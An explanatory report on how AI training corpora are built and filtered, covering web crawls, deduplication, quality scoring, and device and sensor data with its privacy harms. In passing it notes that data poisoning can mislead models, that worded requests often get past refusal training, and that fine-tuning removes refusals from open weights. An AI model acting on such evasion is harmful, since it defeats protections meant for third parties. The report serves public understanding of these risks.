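# Where AI training data comes from, and the dangers of training on uncurated internet and device data

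## What training data is and what "uncurated" means

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, such as text, images, sound, video, computer code and sensor readings. All the training data for one model is called its corpus. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, most of the corpus comes from the public web, and no team could read more than a small fraction of it. Developers choose the sources and write filters, but they discover much of what the model learned only by testing it afterwards.

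### How text turns into knowledge

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through the corpus and at every position predicts the next token from the ones before it. The model's parameters, also known as weights, are the numbers that determine its output, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. Whenever the model gives the real next token a low probability, the training algorithm nudges the parameters so that this token would have come out likelier. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training drives down the quantity

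−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. The sum is small when the model found the text easy to predict.

Although that formula doesn't mention facts, a model can continue "The capital of France is" more accurately if its parameters somehow contain the answer, and it accumulates many such answers over trillions of predictions. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes the result as statistical associations between tokens, held in parameters that people can't simply read.

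Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model of 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a city. Because the people were fictional, the model could not work out one fact from another. The researchers then tested it on sentences whose wording it had never seen for that person, so a right answer had to come from a stored fact rather than a remembered sentence. The model first learned general statistics, such as which cities are common. Its score then stayed for a long time at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals, before it began to learn who was born where. This plateau grew longer almost in proportion to the number of people, and was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

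The test rests on a distinction that matters for the rest of the subject. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is knowledge; being able to reproduce one particular sentence about it is memorisation. Memorisation is how a model comes to repeat somebody's private message. Knowledge is harder to take out, because deleting one page presumably does little if a hundred others state the same thing. (Birthplaces are a very simple sort of fact, though, and a working grasp of chemistry may not behave like a long list of them.)

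Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers, and by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Part of this work, called refusal training, teaches the model to decline certain requests. It comes after the model has already gained knowledge from pretraining. *The Future of Facts* (2026), in its review of earlier research, reports that models acquire new facts slowly through fine-tuning, which may mainly teach them to bring out knowledge they already have from pretraining. If so, refusal training changes what a model will say but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Consistent with this, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped to write, finds that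 cleverly worded requests still get round such safeguards at a high rate.

### A warning from 2021

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that developers were accumulating "documentation debt" by building datasets without documenting them and letting them grow too large to document later. They advised developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect only as much data as that budget could cover. Developers have instead kept building larger datasets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the training set of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at about 370 billion words or tokens and that of Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) at 36 trillion, with language datasets growing 3.7-fold a year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese developer's models, gives 33 trillion tokens for the larger of the two. That model has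 about as many parameters as Google's Switch-C, the largest model in the 2021 paper's table, but its training set is more than fifty times as large. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need over half a million years to read it all.

### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. A full record includes the source from which the developer took each item, who made it, the terms on which the developer took it, and any later changes to it.

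Developers can usually say where scraped web data came from, but often little else. GenLaw, a research group on generative AI and law, points out in its guide to training data that a web address does not identify an author, and that a text's presence on a site does not prove the site had permission to post it. A chat log has at least two authors, and any of them can publish it without asking the others. Hackers stole the emails of Sony executives and posted them. People copy licensed code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and repost it without the licence. In each case, a crawler would record the correct address, but that address would not reliably show who made the material or the terms for using it.

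Some older datasets are easier to trace. MNIST, a 1999 set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits on which a generation of researchers tested their methods, combines two collections from an American standards institute. High school students wrote the digits in one, and Census Bureau employees wrote those in the other. Developers today can still document their data in part. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose training run outsiders can audit. It names four public source collections, lists every filter the developers added, and fixes the order of the training text so that one starting number reproduces it. These records show what the developers changed, but about 80% of the mix is web text, and they do not establish who wrote it.

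### Curated for what?

Almost every large corpus has been filtered in some way, though critics often call such corpora uncurated. Washington (2025) uses the word for the data under today's general-purpose models in *Fragile Foundations*, a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Bender and colleagues used it for large web datasets in 2021, but their paper also describes how such datasets were filtered. GPT-3's developers used a classifier, a small model that sorts documents, to keep the web pages that most resembled Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit. The makers of another well-known corpus removed every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues objected that nobody had measured what else such filters removed. The word list, for example, would have removed some of the pages that gay and transgender people write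 for each other.

Someone nearly always curates training data, but the purpose varies. Quality curation is meant to produce a better model, while safety curation is meant to produce a less dangerous one. GenLaw observes that when developers say they want clean data, they typically mean data that produces a good model. The three filters that the developers of *OPEN-1B* added are a typical example. They kept documents from one source only if an automatic grader gave them at least 3 for educational value, which left about a quarter. They also took only permissively licensed code files of at most one megabyte, and dropped empty documents. None of these filters screens for dangerous content. A clear, accurate graduate text on how pathogens spread would pass, and would probably score well for educational value.

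More precisely, the usual complaint about "uncurated" data is that developers curated it for quality and gave little thought to harm. Quality filters do exclude some harmful text by accident. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that text chosen for educational value also tends to be less abusive, though it still contains harmful examples. It adds that most developers rely on simple rules, such as lists of web addresses and swear words, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

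How much harmful text remains after curation is hard to say, because the answer depends on who or what judges it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a safety classifier over a sample of Dolma 3, an open corpus already curated for quality, and the classifier marked 4.7% of the distinct documents as harmful. The researchers had deliberately set the threshold low to miss little. Of 975 documents they checked from the classifier's severe category, 2.7% were actually severe and 61% were harmless. Typical false alarms included source code, spam and safety data sheets, which tell workers how to handle a chemical. The 4.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how much dangerous text the corpus holds, and better evidence of how easily a classifier confuses text about hazards with dangerous text.

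Safety curation has become more common. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering, lists OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that have publicly mentioned removing harmful content before pretraining. But "harmful content" can mean many things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering that removes duplicates, personal data and sexual material, and says its developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms later. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it filters for safety without having removed any technical texts.

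According to GenLaw, some researchers think a model should be trained on some abusive text so that it can recognise it, and that developers should control the model's output rather than its training data. A model trained without such text may also do badly when a user asks it to summarise an article that contains some. This case for keeping abusive text is reasonable for insults but weaker for instructions that could help kill people, because being able to recognise those instructions is close to being able to supply them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names protocols for biological weapons and images of child sexual abuse as content that benefits no developer, and therefore suggests that competitors could share filters for it.

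### Three different dangers

Discussions of dangerous training data tend to run together three problems that have different victims and need different remedies.

A corpus may contain material that harms the people recorded in it, such as home addresses, medical details, stolen correspondence or images of abuse. Part of the harm happens as soon as someone copies and stores the material, before any model is trained on it. A model can then add to the harm by repeating the material. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, once produced a conversation between two real people, under their actual usernames, about a harassment campaign in which people had leaked personal chats. The natural remedies are to delete or redact such material and to remove duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorise material that appears many times in its training data.

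People also plant material to alter the model, which researchers call data poisoning. Anyone who expects crawlers to collect a web page can write it to influence a model rather than to inform readers. The victims are the people who later rely on the model. Washington recounts that Google's AI search suggested cooking pizza with glue, and that a journalist traced the suggestion to a single Reddit post more than ten years old. The post looks like a joke rather than an attack, and the search product may well have fetched it on the spot instead of learning it in training, so the case only loosely illustrates how one stray document can affect an AI product's answers. Checking provenance is the natural defence, because a competently planted document looks ordinary and its origin may be the only suspicious thing about it.

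Training data can also contain dual-use knowledge, which has legitimate uses but could help someone do serious harm. The gravest cases concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and attacks on computer systems. A document containing such knowledge may be accurate, lawful and written with good intentions, and the victims are third parties who neither appear in the corpus nor use the model. Good provenance does little to reduce this risk, because even a properly licensed textbook from a reputable publisher can contain dangerous knowledge. Redaction does not help much either, because the danger comes from what the model has learned rather than from any one sentence it might repeat.

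The risk from dual-use knowledge depends on uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine. Uplift is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out is much weaker evidence than showing that the models would provide such help.

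### Open and closed weights

How much a developer can do about dual-use knowledge after training depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's computers and users send requests to it. The company can screen requests and answers, keep logs, and fix a fault for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Most developers who publish weights keep their training data private, so outsiders can examine the model and still not know what it was trained on.

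Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the benefits of open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and publishing the weights lets poorer institutions study one, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it without sending sensitive records to another company. Bengio and colleagues also warn that nobody can recall published weights, that the developer cannot see what people do with them, and that users can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples.

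For private data and planted documents, the difference between open and closed models is one of degree, since people in a leaked chat log have already been wronged and a planted document misleads users of either kind of model. For dual-use knowledge, the difference is close to decisive. Most of the safeguards that keep a closed model's knowledge from malicious users are outside the weights, so they aren't included in a download. Someone who downloads an open model gets only refusal training, which they can undo, and whatever the model learned in pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that dual-use information is hard to filter well, because developers care about what the model does for its users rather than its underlying capabilities. It still argues that filtering before training is the safer option as long as later safeguards are neither robust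 nor effective.

A closed model could become an open one if thieves released its weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The same report puts open models less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent tests. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its own model, whose weights are public, trails the frontier in reasoning by roughly three to six months. Any dangerous knowledge in the best closed models is therefore likely to appear within about a year in open models, whose weights anyone can keep, unless the developers of those models leave it out. If they do, anyone who wants to restore it has to find the data and pay for the training.

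## How web pages become a training corpus

Early language-processing researchers worked with small collections of news, literature and government records whose grammar skilled annotators had labelled by hand. According to GenLaw, researchers moved in the 2010s to scraping single websites and then to sampling the whole web, because larger datasets gave better models and annotators could not keep up. A web corpus now starts as billions of unsorted pages, and a series of programs removes most of them.

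The two best-documented cases date from 2024. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, and FineWeb-Edu, a smaller selection from it. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents DCLM, a testbed for comparing training sets, along with a 3.8-trillion-token corpus. Both teams trained small models on different versions of their data and mostly kept the processing steps that improved the models' test scores.

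To see what these steps do to technical text, suppose a national safety agency publishes a 6,000-word web page about an explosion at a chemical plant. The page explains what conditions set off the explosion, why the alarms and relief valves failed to prevent it, and what other plants should change. The agency wrote it to prevent accidents, but someone who wanted to cause one could also learn from it.

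### Crawling and opting out

Most public corpora begin with Common Crawl, a collection of website snapshots that has grown since 2007 and had about 100 snapshots by mid-2024. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another corpus built from Common Crawl, notes that anyone may use the collection for free, even commercially. DCLM's raw pool contains every Common Crawl archive from 2013 to 2022, a total of 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. Li, Fang and colleagues left out later years partly to avoid large amounts of text written by language models.

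A site can turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file listing the parts of the site that a crawler may visit. According to Li, Fang and colleagues, Common Crawl obeys these files and honours requests to delete pages. But the site's owner writes the file, so someone who posts on another person's forum has no say in it, and neither does an author whose article a stranger has copied to an unprotected site.

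Some large sites have gone further. GenLaw reports that Reddit changed its terms of service partly because AI companies were scraping it, and that Twitter limited how much visitors could load, ostensibly for the same reason. Such measures mostly affect new text. A page that Common Crawl collected in 2015 stays in the 2015 snapshot unless somebody asks for its removal, and developers who have already downloaded that snapshot still have the page. Developers also continue to get new pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a mid-sized model, used Common Crawl data up to October 2025. A corpus records only the pages that a crawler collected, so none of these totals shows how much text developers have lost to the opt-outs.

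Opt-outs probably change the mix of pages that crawlers collect. Publishers who sell their writing have a reason to block crawlers, while public agencies want as many readers as possible. A safety agency, for example, has no reason to block crawlers from its accident reports, so they collect them.

### Extracting the text and identifying the language

Much of a web page is code, menus, adverts and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies each page both in raw form and as plain text, but the plain text still contains a lot of menu items. Li, Fang and colleagues trained models on this plain text and on text that two other tools extracted from the raw pages. They compared the models on 22 tests, scaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on Common Crawl's plain text scored 20.7, while those trained on the other tools' text scored 24.1 and 24.5. The team chose the tool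 that led to the 24.1 score because it ran eight times as fast as the one that led to 24.5.

A small classifier then estimates the page's language. FineWeb kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. The accident report is in ordinary English, so it passes easily.

Filtering pages by language leaves fragments of other languages behind. Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some of them quoted a line or two of French, and researchers could get basic French out of the model. Scattered fragments can evidently teach a model something its developers meant to leave out, which is a concern when they want to exclude more sensitive material.

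### Blocklists and rules

Developers next filter pages against lists of banned addresses. FineWeb's list covers adult sites, and DCLM's final corpus also excludes addresses that contain certain words. These lists remove fairly little. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a corpus that the Chinese company Meituan built from twelve years of Common Crawl, reports that the address list cut 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion. The filter checks only the address, not the text, and the accident report passes because government agencies are not on the list.

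Rules about the shape of the text remove much more. C4, a corpus from 2019, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this was the most useful single rule in C4 but that it removed about 30% of the tokens, so they looked for something gentler. They took one set of pages that they knew made good training data and another that made bad training data, computed more than 50 statistics for each, and looked for statistics on which the two sets differed. This gave them 16 candidate rules. After training a model with each, they kept three, which drop a page if

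- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about one percentage point.

The accident report passes these rules because it consists of full sentences in long paragraphs. But if the agency put its tables of pressure and temperature readings on a separate page, that page would probably fail because it would have short lines and little punctuation. The standard rules tend to reject technical material in general. One rule drops pages with an alphabetic share below 80%, which removes spam and garbled text but also pages full of formulas.

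Li, Zhou and colleagues considered this a fault. They lowered that threshold to 26%, loosened or deleted seven other rules, and exempted any page that a model had classified as mathematics, science or code from all the rules. Their version kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the standard rules would have kept 12.7 billion. CuraWeb would presumably include the readings page. The older rules removed some technical text by accident, but developers now have a commercial reason to put it back.

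### Removing duplicates

The web contains many duplicate pages. In CuraWeb's source data, removing exact copies alone reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Near-copies are harder to find because a mirrored page may differ from the original by a date or a footer. The usual method for finding them is MinHash.

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of different word runs they share divided by the number of different runs that appear in either text. For example, "the relief valve failed at noon on Monday" and "the relief valve failed at noon on Tuesday" each contain six overlapping three-word runs. They share five, and each has one of its own, which makes seven different runs. Their similarity is therefore 5/7, or about 0.71.

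Nobody could compare billions of documents with each other in this way, so MinHash reduces each document to a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every run of words a fixed but random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Suppose one function gives the five shared runs the numbers 52, 17, 88, 34 and 71, the Monday run 60 and the Tuesday run 9. The program keeps 17 for the first sentence and 9 for the second, so the two don't match. Another function might give the shared runs 41, 73, 12, 95 and 28, the Monday run 66 and the Tuesday run 50, so the program keeps 12 for both. The kept numbers match whenever the smallest of the seven numbers belongs to a shared run. Every run is equally likely to get the smallest number, so this happens with probability 5/7, and with many hash functions the share of matches is a good estimate of the similarity.

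Penedo and colleagues used runs of five words and 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 groups of 8. They counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 77% for 0.75 and more than 99.9% for 0.9. The program then keeps one document at random from each cluster of duplicates.

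The team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained with no deduplication at all. When they examined one snapshot from 2013, the 10% they had kept was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. Presumably good pages stay online and turn up in later snapshots, while a page that appears only once is more often junk. The team therefore removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

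As a result, a page that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb many times. If another site mirrors the accident report, MinHash will probably remove one of the two copies from each snapshot, but the other may remain in every snapshot that included the report. DCLM also contains many near-copies. Instead of MinHash, its builders used a method that removes passages made up mostly of word sequences that have already appeared, and they applied it separately to 100 portions of the data. When Li, Fang and colleagues checked the whole finished corpus with MinHash, it marked 85% of the documents for removal. They saw no sign that these near-copies had hurt the model's test scores.

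No single method catches every duplicate. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl, and only a search for exact repeated strings could find it. Li, Zhou and colleagues also compared documents by meaning, to catch pages that use one template with different numbers, such as salary calculators for each American state. They worried that specialist documents would look alike merely because they share a vocabulary. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check pairs in the highest band of similarity, and it classified 37.5% of them as non-duplicates. They then removed a document only if it resembled several others, which lowered the error rate to 28%. This rule could still remove a few accident reports from a series by one agency, because they all share the same headings and terms.

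Deduplication removes repeated wording but usually leaves the facts in place. A newspaper story, a trade magazine article and a lecture handout about the same explosion would count as three different documents, and all of them could stay in the corpus alongside the report.

### Scoring for quality

After filtering pages with rules and removing duplicates, developers increasingly use a model to judge the quality of each page. Selecting pages for quality is older than today's chatbots. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points, relying on Reddit users' votes to identify pages worth reading.

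For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 grade the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. To grade all of FineWeb with much less computation, they trained a classifier to imitate Llama 3's grades. They kept the pages that the classifier scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on this selection scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on the full FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

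The team asked Llama 3 to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. Teaching and history were among the topics whose share grew most, while the shares of business, entertainment and travel shrank. Even so, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic papers, Wikipedia and computer code better than the model trained on plain FineWeb. Li, Zhou and colleagues used their own classifier to rate several corpora for knowledge content. FineWeb-Edu scored highest, at about twice the score of their own web text after cleaning by rules alone. These results are fairly direct evidence that educational scoring selects technical text in science and code. That it also selects engineering text is more a reasonable guess, based on the fact that such text also explains how things work.

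Rathi and Radford wanted to test whether filtering could remove medical knowledge from a model, so they needed an unfiltered model that had some. They report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that even models of 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on the relevant tests after training on plain FineWeb, so they switched to FineWeb-Edu to give their models enough biomedical text. This was an early observation and they give no scores, but it suggests that a filter designed around school lessons can give a small model enough medical knowledge for such an experiment, when it would otherwise have little that tests can measure. The same filter may well add knowledge of chemistry or microbiology, though nobody chose it for those subjects either.

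DCLM defines quality differently. Li, Fang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 400,000 examples. Half were random web pages. The other half, the examples of good text, were model-written answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The researchers kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest. A language model trained on those pages scored 41.0 on the 22 tests, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia.

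The researchers also asked 16 students and professors of AI to judge 499 pages. The filter that agreed best with their judgments produced a worse model than filters that agreed with them less. Developers of these filters therefore count a page as good if training on it raises a model's test scores, whatever a person might think of the page. Many of the tests are exams in factual and scientific knowledge.

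The accident report might score below 3 for educational value, because Llama 3's scores favoured school-level material and the report is long and specialised. A teacher's summary of the same accident would be more likely to reach 3. DCLM's classifier would probably rate the report more favourably, because the report explains in clear prose why something happened. CuraWeb's scores for knowledge and reasoning should favour it as well. The report also seems likely to do well on CuraWeb's safety score, because it was written to prevent explosions.

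Scoring may matter less in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained repeatedly on a small pool of web text with models trained repeatedly on what each of five filters kept from the same pool. With enough training, models of at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered pool. The pools held at most 10 billion tokens, so the result may not carry over to corpora a thousand times larger. If it does, developers with plenty of computing power would have less reason to filter for quality, and any harmful text that those filters now remove by accident would stay in.

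### Mixing and annealing

Developers commonly combine web text with code, books, encyclopedias and research papers. GenLaw gives the example of The Pile, a public corpus from 2020 whose makers added medical papers from PubMed, court opinions and code from GitHub. It also says that dataset creators make many such choices without testing them, because a separate training run for each one would cost too much.

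Li, Fang and colleagues tested replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and answers from technical forums. This improved models trained on C4 by 2.2 points but made models trained on DCLM's own web text 1.2 points worse. Perhaps strict filtering had already left DCLM with web text that provided most of the benefit of the extra sources. They still added collections of code and mathematics, about 7% of the total, to the training data for their largest model so that it would also be useful for programming and mathematical tasks.

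Technical knowledge can also enter the corpus through specialist sources. If an engineer analyses the same explosion in a journal, and the article arrives in a ready-made collection of papers, it doesn't have to pass the rules applied to web pages. The article may also contain more detail than the agency's page.

In the last stage of pretraining, often called annealing or the cool-down, the training algorithm makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters. Developers often change the data mix at this point so that the model finishes on their best data. In DCLM's largest run, 70% of the cool-down data came from the web text, filtered with an even stricter quality threshold, and 30% came from mathematical collections. The team ran two cool-downs, of 200 and 270 billion tokens, and averaged the resulting models.

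A developer who wants a model that is good at chemistry could do the same with chemistry papers. If the accident report's score passed the stricter threshold, the report would appear again near the end of training. DCLM's process includes no check on what a reader could do with the information.

### How much survives

The published figures are not quite comparable, because some are in tokens and others in documents, and the order of the steps varies. One source of these figures is *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese drawn from the Portuguese web archive.

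| Corpus | Source | What remains after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | Penedo and colleagues | 36 trillion tokens after address, language and basic rule filters; 20 trillion after near-duplicate removal; 15 trillion after further rules; 1.3 trillion after educational scoring |
| DCLM | Li, Fang and colleagues | 200 billion raw documents; 3.2 billion in the finished corpus |
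| CuraWeb | Li, Zhou and colleagues | 184.9 billion raw documents; 41.4 billion after exact-copy removal; 39.1 billion after the address list; 34.2 billion after rules; 23.2 billion after quality scoring; 7.97 billion after MinHash; 6.42 billion after comparison by meaning |
| Fine PT-PT Web | *Fine PT-PT Web* | 3.44 billion entries after the address list; 1.65 billion after text extraction; 731 million after rules; 148 million after duplicate removal |

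DCLM keeps 1.6% of its raw documents and CuraWeb about 3.5%, before a final round of sampling reduces CuraWeb to 2 trillion tokens. In a comparison of 3-billion-parameter models trained on equal amounts of text from five corpora, CuraWeb had the highest average score (48.1%), followed by DCLM (46.3%), Nemotron-CC (45.7%), Dolma 3 (45.3%) and FineWeb-Edu (44.3%). Most of CuraWeb's lead came from MMLU and school mathematics problems, so here too the top-scoring corpus was the one best suited to technical questions. However, CuraWeb's own developers ran the comparison and chose the tests.

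### What cleaning gets wrong

Lists of banned words also remove harmless pages. Bender and colleagues raised this objection in 2021, citing writing by gay and transgender people. FineWeb adopted several of C4's rules but does not mention the banned-word rule among them. DCLM's blocklist, however, checks web addresses for words from a public list of obscenities. This could remove a support forum with one of those words in its name along with the pornography, although nobody appears to have counted how often this happens.

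Quality scoring can have a similar effect without any list. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse than one trained on plain FineWeb at predicting tweets in African American English, and also posts from Reddit and from 4chan, a message board known for abuse. The classifier therefore seems to have marked down informal writing regardless of author or topic. CuraWeb's quality filter removed pages from online communities at well above the average rate, mostly because the text was fragmentary or badly formatted. Small groups that talk mainly on forums are likely to lose more of their writing than groups with newspapers and universities.

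FineWeb, DCLM and CuraWeb are all English corpora, and other languages have less text to draw on. Fine PT-PT Web, a Portuguese corpus, has 41 billion tokens. That is more than fifty times what an earlier Portuguese project took from the same archive, but FineWeb is over 350 times larger. About 85% of the Portuguese text comes from media sites and blogs. Teams working in other languages also inherit settings that English-speaking developers chose. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, uses the same MinHash settings as FineWeb, with runs of five words. One Turkish word often expresses what takes several words in English, so a five-word run covers more meaning and the method may miss more near-copies.

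A recent alternative to a general crawl is to collect only text that may be freely reused. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes one such collection, Common Corpus, which holds 2 trillion tokens in many languages, all free of copyright or under permissive licences. The researchers had to discard older printed documents that were full of scanning errors. An official accident report would often qualify for such a collection, since many governments let anyone reuse what they publish.

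### What developers disclose

Much less is known about the corpora behind the leading commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so Common Crawl may not be a good guide to what they collect. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets, and that Meta released Llama 3's weights for anyone to download but not its pretraining data. Li, Fang and colleagues found that the documentation for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models gave at most a coarse description of the training data.

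Some developers outside the largest American companies give more detail. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* report describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens and lists its web processing steps: a blocklist of malicious sites, a classifier that keeps only English and Chinese, MinHash deduplication, and two quality filters made by fine-tuning existing models. FineWeb and DCLM published essentially the same steps. The biggest developers probably use some version of them too, but an outsider cannot tell from this where they set their thresholds, how much technical material they add at the end, or whether a particular accident report got through.

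## How devices, sensors and recorded work become training data

Device data is what machines record while in use. Unlike web pages, which people write for others to read, it mostly captures people who are busy with something else, such as driving to work or filling in a spreadsheet. Developers want it because the web has plenty of text about such activities but few records of anyone doing them. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI laboratory, said in 2024 that for many of the skills developers wanted, "the biggest blocker is actually a lack of data", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

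Most device data never becomes public. Outsiders can't search a car company's video archive the way they can search Common Crawl for a particular page. They learn about this data mainly from privacy policies, lawsuits, leaks and workers who talk to reporters.

### From a sensor to a model

A device may start recording when the user says a phrase or when its software detects an event it was set to look for, or it may record all the time. It may then compress the recording or blur faces before uploading some or all of it. Once the recording is on the company's servers, software and human annotators add labels, such as a box around each pedestrian or a sentence about what a hand is doing. The company discards what it considers useless or too sensitive and adds the rest to a training set.

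A model that recognises things is trained on images paired with labels. A robot, or an agent (a program that operates a computer on a user's behalf), is usually trained on observations paired with actions. Training works much as it does for text, except that the model predicts each action from what the demonstrator saw at that moment. The training algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever the demonstrator did, including poor choices.

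The order of these steps matters for privacy. A filter just before training does nothing about an annotator who has already watched the clip.

### Vehicles and robots

A car with cameras on every side records far more video than its maker could upload, so the maker has to choose which footage to collect. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, explained at a computer-vision conference how Tesla chose. Engineers gave customers' cars a list of 221 triggers, such as the camera and the radar disagreeing, or the car entering a tunnel. When one occurred, the car saved a clip of about ten seconds for upload. New vision software also ran in the cars without steering them, which helped engineers find the situations it got wrong. After seven rounds Tesla had a million clips with six billion labels. Software produced most of the labels, and human annotators checked its work.

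Such a system is designed to collect unusual events, some of which are private. In April 2023 Reuters reported, based on interviews with nine former employees, that Tesla staff had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One showed a naked man approaching a car. Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions.

There are far fewer robots than cars, so robotics laboratories have to produce most of their data deliberately. Typically a person steers a robot arm by remote control while a computer saves the camera images and commands several times a second. Because one laboratory can record only a limited amount this way, Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration that Google DeepMind led in 2023, combined 60 existing datasets into one format, with more than a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot. For laboratories with little data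 of their own, a model trained on the shared collection succeeded about 50% more often than the methods they had developed for their own robots. The shared format doesn't correct for differences in how carefully the operators worked.

Filming people is cheaper than steering robots. In November 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* described a worker in southern India who folded hand towels hundreds of times a day with a camera on his forehead, for a company that sells such videos to robot developers. The same month an American start-up released Egocentric-10K, about 10,000 hours of video from cameras that more than 2,000 factory workers wore on the job. This video contains no motor commands, so developers have to estimate the position of the hands in each frame and convert it into movements a robot can make. It may also show colleagues' faces and the layout of the production line. It is also hard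 for factory workers to refuse when their manager hands out the cameras.

*MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that annotators in Venezuela had posted images from Roomba vacuum cleaners online, including one of a woman on a toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the images came from development models, whose users had signed agreements to share data for training. Ordinary models also send data to the company. According to Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, iRobot's privacy policy says that connected vacuums may transmit floor maps, room names, floor types, detected objects and the robot's movements.

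### Cameras worn on the body

The best-documented wearable camera is in the glasses that Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. The Ray-Ban model accounted for 81.3% of AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, according to figures in CNA's *Warby Parker bets on Google AI glasses for growth*. When the wearer says "Hey Meta" and asks about something in view, the camera takes an image, which goes to Meta's servers for an answer. A feature called "live AI" keeps the camera and microphone running for the whole session. Jacobs explains in *Meta's smart glasses raise privacy alarms as data labelers review intimate recordings* that Meta's terms allow it to keep these interactions and have people review them.

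Meta publicly confirmed in 2024 that it might use images and videos shared with its assistant to improve the AI, according to PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice*. Photos that wearers take without using the assistant are supposed to stay on the device. But many buyers want the glasses for the assistant, so the exemption covers less of what they record than it might seem to.

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with annotators in Nairobi who worked for Sama, a Meta contractor. The annotators labelled and described objects in footage from Meta's glasses. They said they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank cards and the insides of homes. One said of the people in the videos that "if they knew they wouldn't be recording" (Fortune, 2026). Software was supposed to blur faces before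 the annotators saw them, but workers said it sometimes failed.

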